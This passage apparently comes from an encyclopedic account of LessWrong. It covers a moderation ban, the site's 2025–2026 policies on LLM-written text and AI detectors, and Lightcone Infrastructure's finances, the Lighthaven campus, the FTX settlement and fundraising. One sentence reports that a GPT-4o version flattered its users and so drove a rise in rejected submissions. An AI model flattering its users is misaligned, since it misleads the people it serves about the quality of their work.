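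Habryka made the decision alone. He had considered appointing a panel of judges, but thought its members would have too little at stake to do the job well. He said people who disagreed could leave, complain, publish their objections on the site, or try to persuade Yudkowsky or Lightcone's board to replace him. Yet when a user posted the question "Which top authors did Said Achmiz drive away?", Habryka removed it from public listings and made it a comment under his announcement, because he didn't want the argument to restart in many places. This undercut his assurance that critics could publish their objections, although Davis's far longer attack did appear as a post. One reader found the ban extremely reasonable, while another, in the discussion on LessWrong, called it "a critical step backwards for this site".

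### Machine-written text

By 2025 chatbots were directing hundreds to thousands of people to LessWrong every day, and many people were submitting text written by a large language model (LLM). The amount of new content more than tripled that year, and much of it broke the site's AI rules. Rejections jumped in March, which Habryka blamed on a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. A redesigned moderation screen cut processing time by about 40%. Even if that saving applied to every submission, a tripling of submissions would have left the moderators with about 1.8 times as much work as before.

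The team's *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (March 2025) set a rough minimum of one minute's work for every 50 words. Writers had to verify what they included, vouch for the result and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. They could put unedited AI text in a labelled section that readers had to click to open, as long as the post made sense without it. First-time writers could not use AI text at all.

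The policy also required AI agents to have a human collaborator in order to post. It made an exception for an agent that had information few people knew and good reason to believe that publishing it would make a good future for humanity substantially more likely. The team kept these rules when it replaced the rest of the policy a year later.

The rule against writing in the style of an AI assistant largely cancelled the permission to use AI. Models tend to write in that style unless someone works to prevent it, so a writer could put in the time, check every fact and still break the rule. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026), the team called the result a "de-facto ban", which it had enforced mostly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on existing ones.

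The new policy, from March 2026, allows any amount of LLM output if the author puts it in a content block, a section headed with the model's name. The table shows how the rules apply to common cases, including some that moderators clarified in the comments.

| How the text came about | Does it need a block? |
|---|---|
| A model wrote it and a person revised it | Yes |
| A person wrote it and a model rewrote several sentences in a row | Yes |
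| A person wrote it and a model changed a few scattered sentences | No |
| A person dictated it and a model lightly tidied the transcript | No |
| A person wrote it, using facts or arguments that a model found | No |
| A model wrote computer code | No |

Software now automatically rejects posts if the text outside the content blocks looks too much like a model wrote it. The team extended this check from new users to established ones and lowered the score that triggers a rejection. A new user's post is still unlikely to be approved if it consists mostly of content blocks.

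The moderators' reasoning draws on Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, which argues that readers want to engage with the mind behind the words, and that LLM text has none. The moderators rely on a weaker claim, that the text didn't come from the person who posted it. If a reader asks why an author is so confident about a sentence, the author may have to admit that he didn't write it and, on rereading, doesn't believe it. Heavy editing by a model carries the same risk, since the model can add qualifications and swap words that change the meaning without the author noticing.

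Neel Nanda, an AI interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the rule lumped together very different ways of working. He often dictates a full draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the output. He thought readers would assume they could skip anything in a content block. Under his reading of the rule, he would have had to label several of his popular posts as LLM content, and he said he would instead have broken the rule or published them on his own blog.

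Habryka replied that he hadn't had dictation in mind, and that light editing of a transcript was fine. The site's detector had given all four posts Nanda listed a score of zero. Nanda then suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a text as if they had written it. Habryka said this was roughly his own standard, but that he didn't trust people to apply it, because even users with high karma had misjudged their own posts. He offered to check doubtful cases before publication.

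This settled Nanda's case, but the rule remained hard to enforce because it depends on how someone produced a text, and a detector can only examine the finished words. A writer who disguises heavy use of a model may avoid detection, while one who follows the rule puts the same sort of text in a block that readers skip. Detectors can also flag human writing by mistake. One newcomer reported that two commercial tools had rated three of his own papers as 55% to 70% likely to be AI-written.

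Arnold wanted a stricter approach. He thought that publishing a sentence implies it is interesting and worth adding to the conversation, even if it doesn't express a personal belief. He would have advised most people not to let models write for them, and would have made the blocks look like quotations. As released, the blocks differed from ordinary text mainly in their typeface, and several readers didn't notice where one began or ended. Habryka had kept them subtle because he thought obtrusive labels would discourage people from using them.

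Another user worried that good automated research would go elsewhere. Someone who got an AI to produce a useful alignment study would have to persuade people to read it despite the label, when its quality should be enough. A moderator answered that authors could use LLMs for as much of the research as they liked, since the rule covered only the prose. He also thought that models couldn't yet do such research on their own, and that when they could, the results would most likely come from AI companies first. This second point depends on what models could do in early 2026, so it gets weaker as they improve. An established researcher can avoid most of the problem by writing a summary and putting the AI's full report in a block below it. This is harder for an outsider, whose first post needs the moderators' approval.

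The EA Forum took a different approach in July 2026 and began automatically labelling posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. It uses Pangram, a commercial detector that Arnold also mentioned as a test on LessWrong. The forum had previously asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some added needless notices while others passed off barely edited AI text as substantially their own. Posts with low scores get no label. Authors can see the result while drafting and dispute it with the moderators.

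This requires less of authors and lets readers decide whether to read a post that LessWrong would have rejected. But a label on the whole post doesn't show which paragraphs a model wrote, and a detector's score can't show whether the author believes them.

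## Lightcone Infrastructure's money and property, 2021–2026

LessWrong has to pay its moderators and programmers, but the site earns almost nothing. Habryka estimated in 2024 that advertisers would pay about $2 per thousand page views. At 20 million views a year, ads would bring in $40,000, while the site costs more than $1 million a year. Donors have covered the difference, and from 2021 they also supported an office and then a hotel.

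### From a website to a campus

By September 2021 the team, still legally part of CFAR, was making grants, running events, supporting other forums and providing office space in the San Francisco Bay Area. Habryka explained in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (2021) that the name "LessWrong" no longer described most of this work. A shorter notice on the EA Forum, *The LessWrong team is now Lightcone Infrastructure*, advertised for a programmer for the site, someone to help build a campus, and an engineer for the S-Process, software that lets many independent evaluators recommend grants. Lightcone built the S-Process for Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-created Skype, and for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme he largely finances. Lightcone offered 30% less than industry pay, so someone who could earn $450,000 elsewhere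 might get $315,000.

The Lightcone Offices had opened in Berkeley that August for people working on AI risk, effective altruism and rationality. Habryka and Pace (2023) estimated in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that 500 to 600 people used them, including guests and partygoers. Rent was $70,000 a month, food and drink $35,000 and contractors $5,000. With about $75,000 a year of staff time, the offices cost roughly $1.4 million a year.

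In January 2023 Habryka and Pace told members that the offices would close by the end of March. They had planned to move the offices to a hotel that Lightcone had just bought, but Habryka wanted a clean break so that he could reconsider what he owed the people he was supporting. He suspected that much alignment research was hard to distinguish from work that just made AI more capable. People worried about AI had also contributed a lot to its progress, and many people he talked to found it hard to think clearly in their social environment.

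Pace mainly thought the team could do something better with its time. But he also observed that if the offices had existed five years earlier, they would probably have welcomed Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed two months before. One reader couldn't see why wanting to delay AI was a reason to close an office, though he found the worries about alignment research and clear thinking more persuasive. Those worries could also have justified the smaller step of choosing members more carefully.

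### The Rose Garden Inn

Lightcone completed its purchase of the Rose Garden Inn, a hotel in Berkeley, for $16.5 million around 4 November 2022. Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company that Tallinn owns, lent Lightcone $20 million, which left $3.5 million for repairs and renovation. Lightcone pays only the interest, at 5% or $1 million a year, so it still owes the full $20 million. The property secures the loan, so Slimrock could take it if Lightcone stopped paying.

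The renovation cost more than the loan covered. In one year Lightcone spent $6.25 million on it, including salaries, and estimated that this added about $3.2 million to the property's value. *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings* announced the opening of the renovated campus, which has seven buildings and charges roughly $100 to $250 per person per day. Projects that Lightcone thinks are good for the world pay less.

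Habryka later tried to work out what the move from the offices had cost. Lightcone had put in about $3 million beyond the loan, mostly from SFF and the foundation Open Philanthropy, and had lost about $1.5 million on operations. Keeping the offices open over the same period would have cost about $2 million, so the extra cost was

$3 million + $1.5 million − $2 million = $2.5 million.

This assumes that the renovated property was worth the $20 million Lightcone owed on it. If it were worth 10% less, the extra cost would be $4.5 million. Habryka thought that Lighthaven had made sense even without FTX's money, but that nobody would have taken the risk without the optimism FTX had created.

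### The FTX claim

In 2022, FTX's charitable foundation gave money to CFAR and Lightcone and discussed the purchase of the inn with CFAR. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, a week after the purchase. The people managing a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover gifts it made before it failed, since that money might otherwise have gone to its creditors. In 2024, FTX's estate sued for almost $5 million.

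That June, the *Guardian* reported the claim under the headline *Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties. FTX wants its $5m back*. The article said supporters of eugenics and scientific racism had spoken at events at Lighthaven. The cryptocurrency news site Protos (2024) repeated the report and described Manifest, a conference on prediction markets that had just taken place there. Tickets cost $499, and the guests included someone who had written a paper defending eugenics. An outside group organised Manifest, so the guest list reflects its choices more than Lightcone's, though Lightcone chose to rent it the space.

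Lightcone denied that FTX's money had gone into the inn. One EA Forum commenter pointed out that both sides had legal reasons for their accounts, because the estate would benefit from a link to a valuable property and Lightcone would benefit from denying one. Another writer called the *Guardian*'s article a smear that relied on guilt by association and contained several factual errors, one of which the newspaper corrected. Neither objection affected the estate's claim to the grants, which didn't depend on conference speakers.

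When people asked whether the lawsuit endangered Lighthaven, Habryka said it was mostly safe because a company of Tallinn's held all the equity. Lighthaven LLC, a subsidiary of Lightcone, owns the property on paper. But if the property was worth about $20 million and Lightcone owed Slimrock $20 million, a sale would have left almost nothing for anyone else.

Lightcone settled with the estate. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, a company that manages much of his giving, supplied $1.7 million towards the settlement and treated it as an advance on later donations. When SFF's evaluators recommend a grant to Lightcone, Tallinn expects to pay half and withhold the rest until he has withheld $1.29 million. Lightcone will therefore not receive full grants again until the evaluators have recommended $2.58 million in total. The remaining $410,000 of the $1.7 million is in effect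 a gift.

### Losing a major funder

Open Philanthropy, which mainly directed the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had been one of Lightcone's largest supporters. After backing Lightcone in September 2022, the foundation recommended a further $2.96 million over two years, according to its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023). LessWrong and exploratory projects were to receive $2.59 million, and the other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work, from which the foundation was already withdrawing.

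Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, stopped supporting the rest after Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, decided to leave this broad area of giving. Habryka says that political and reputational constraints prevented new grants, and that Open Philanthropy seems to keep Lightcone on some kind of blacklist. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of its grants to Lightcone, said that because of Good Ventures' decision, his team never decided whether to continue funding Lightcone or how much to give, and he wasn't sure what it would have concluded. The loss of funding is therefore poor evidence that the evaluators had come to think badly of LessWrong, though they hadn't approved another grant either.

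Lightcone Infrastructure moved from CFAR into a separate nonprofit, which Habryka runs. At the end of 2024 it asked the public for $3 million, partly because it had put off a $1 million interest payment during the disruption from FTX's collapse. It raised just over $2 million. Habryka was preparing to cover the shortfall by borrowing against a neighbouring property that Lightcone owned, worth about $1 million, until SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund provided grants in mid-2025.

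Lightcone's six core staff earned a total of $1.4 million a year, or about $233,000 each. One reader suggested that they halve their pay, which would have saved $700,000 a year, but they were already making less than they could elsewhere. The same reader thought Lighthaven should charge its regular customers nearly as much as they were willing to pay, since those customers would lose the venue if Lightcone went bankrupt.

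### What happens at Lighthaven

Outside organisations run almost all the events at Lighthaven. In 2024 Lightcone often asked an organiser for the highest price at which Lighthaven would still be as good as the next-best venue, then charged halfway between that price and the extra cost to Lightcone of holding the event. If an event added $100,000 to Lightcone's costs and the organiser would have paid up to $200,000, the price would be $150,000, and each side would gain $50,000.

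Organisers on average put the value at about twice the extra cost, as in this example, so the value was about 1.33 times the revenue. Habryka applied this ratio to his forecast of $3.1 million in event revenue for 2025 and got $4.1 million of value, more than the campus cost to run. The estimate depends on organisers reporting honestly, but they had a reason to understate the value to get a lower price. It also counts only what events are worth to their organisers, and Habryka says it should persuade only donors who would fund those organisations.

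Lightcone ran two of the 2025 events itself. LessOnline, an annual gathering of bloggers and their readers, drew more than 600 people. The 360 who filled in the feedback form rated it 8.5 out of 10 on average. The event made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000, after barely breaking even in 2024.

In November, 41 writers came to the campus for Inkhaven, a residency in which each had to publish every day. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts that appeared on LessWrong that month (28%). Their posts averaged 50 karma, compared with 27.8 for other posts, and were about three times as likely to reach the month's top 20, where they took 11 places. Some of this difference must be because many residents were already accomplished writers, and they may also have voted for one another's work. Still, one regular user said the residency had changed how he used the site. In September he had found the best discussion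 in the short-form section, but by November it had moved back to full posts.

Inkhaven residents paid between $2,000 and $4,000, about half of them received financial help, and sponsors contributed about $75,000. Habryka estimates that the residency still cost Lightcone about $50,000, mainly because Lightcone couldn't rent out most of the campus for a month.

Many readers meet outside Berkeley. In *Open Thread 413* (2025), on his current blog, *Astral Codex Ten*, Scott Alexander mentions in-person meetups around the world.

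### The 2025 accounts and the 2026 appeal

Lighthaven's costs in 2025 included running the campus and that year's interest. Lightcone also had to make the payment it had put off from 2024.

| 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven's costs | $3.6 million |
| Lighthaven's revenue | −$3.2 million |
| LessWrong and other projects, after their own income | $1.7 million |
| Interest deferred from 2024 | $1.0 million |
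| **Needed from donors** | **$3.1 million** |

Without the $1 million of interest for 2025, Lighthaven would have made a surplus of about $600,000. Lightcone has applied for an exemption from property tax and would get back about $300,000 if it succeeds. That would raise the surplus before interest to about $900,000, still slightly less than the interest. The "other projects" included the website for *AI 2027*, for which Lightcone received about $100,000, less than it spent on salaries for the work.

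Lighthaven was also about to lose its biggest customer. MATS, which trains alignment researchers, had booked the campus for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, but was moving its summer programme to a building of its own. Habryka expected shorter events to bring in more per day in the long run, but doubted that Lighthaven could switch to them within a year. By June 2026, Lighthaven had few bookings for the autumn.

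With no deferred interest to pay, Lightcone needed about $2 million to carry on in 2026, and it asked for $3 million. It had less than a month's expenses in the bank. Habryka said Lightcone needed at least $1.4 million to survive, and would have to mortgage the neighbouring property even then. Below that amount, he expected to close Lightcone and begin selling Lighthaven. He promised to find a good home for LessWrong's content, but didn't expect to run the site himself on a much smaller budget.

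SFF offered to add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million of donations, for a maximum of $325,000. Lightcone had applied for 25%, but the settlement agreement halved it. By June 2026 donors had given $1,457,155 through *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, Lightcone's page on a donation site. This figure is a minimum because Lightcone also accepted money in other ways, but it was already just above the level at which Habryka had expected to close.

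Lightcone gained a possible source of income in 2026, when it opened a platform for philanthropists who give away at least $100,000 a year. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes the platform. Evaluators recommend grants, and funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. For example, funders giving $3 million and $1 million would pay $300,000 and $100,000 towards a $400,000 project. Funders can see almost all the evaluations before they commit any money.

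Lightcone takes 3% of the grants and evaluators get 2%. According to the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka expected about $20 million in the first round and hoped for larger rounds every three months. A $20 million round would bring Lightcone $600,000, and four would bring $2.4 million, more than the donations it needed for 2026. Lightcone would have to pay for the platform out of this income, and it would earn more whenever funders gave more, whether or not the extra grants were good. Funders have since settled the first round's grants.

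### Whether to donate

The best quantitative evidence of Lightcone's impact comes from two surveys by Open Philanthropy, which asked people it thought were doing promising work what had helped them get there. About 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023. For the first survey, Open Philanthropy gave more weight to respondents whose work it expected to matter more, and compared each organisation's cost with the influence respondents credited to it. LessWrong cost $46 per point of impact, compared with $88 for the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, $273 for CFAR's workshops, and $9 for SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically talented school pupils that relied mostly on volunteers.

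In 2023, respondents named 80,000 Hours 125 times among their most important influences, LessWrong 40 times (excluding Yudkowsky's writing) and Lightcone's other work 15 times. Habryka divided these counts by rough budgets and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for Lightcone and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours. But the foundation had rounded each count to the nearest five, so Lightcone's total of 55 could have been 51, which would lower its figure to 6.3, below that of 80,000 Hours. Habryka called the exercise an abuse of numbers and concluded only that Lightcone was competitive with the best options.

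Rose thought the general method made sense but explained why it might overstate LessWrong's value. The foundation had invited people who were doing well, so they were likely to report good influences, and he doubted that the survey captured harm. The survey also couldn't show whether the same discussions would have happened on another site. A donor also needs to know what additional money would achieve, and a forum whose users write most of the content might do nearly as well with less. Rose guessed that returns fell off more steeply for LessWrong than for many other grantees, perhaps by three to ten times, though he said he had made the number up. He still thought that readers who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably count it among their best options.

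Mikhail Samin, who urged people not to donate, objected that Lightcone spends far more than it costs to run LessWrong. He was right about the difference, since in 2024 Habryka estimated the site's annual costs at about $120,000 for servers and about $800,000 for the labour of about four people, much less than Lightcone's whole budget. But Lighthaven covers most of its costs. Without the deferred interest, donors would have needed to give $2.1 million in 2025, including $1.7 million for LessWrong and the other projects.

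Samin also objected that Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke. Lightcone had said from the start that it would rent to many kinds of customers to cover its costs, but donors who think OpenAI is endangering everyone may not accept that reason. Samin further accused Habryka of putting personal conflicts above shared goals. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, thought Lightcone's standards of honesty and integrity were perhaps the highest in the field. He and his wife gave $10,000, but he worried that by making "nerdy weirdos" the best-known messengers about AI risk, the site might have made powerful people less likely to listen.

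Some donors wanted to support only part of the organisation. One would gladly have recommended Lighthaven but thought LessWrong might be harmful, because its weighted votes encouraged groupthink and its posts might otherwise have appeared on independent blogs. Another thought LessWrong was a clear success but doubted it needed more features.

A third compared Lightcone with groups working on AI policy, using invented numbers. In the example, there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth 1 point, and Lightcone makes all of them 20% better, which adds 2 points. Well-chosen policy work adds 5. The conclusion depends on the 20% figure, which nobody has measured. If Lightcone improved everything by 50%, its contribution would equal that of the policy work.

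It is hard to find a neutral judge of Lightcone because so many people who know the field also know its staff. About half of SFF's evaluators usually have to recuse themselves when it considers Lightcone, often because they are friends with the staff. Many of those who recommend donating have also benefited from LessWrong, and some give for that reason. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave $3,000 in the 2024 appeal, an amount that would roughly pay for LessWrong if everyone who used it followed a similar policy. He thought that money beyond the $3 million Lightcone needed would probably do more good elsewhere.
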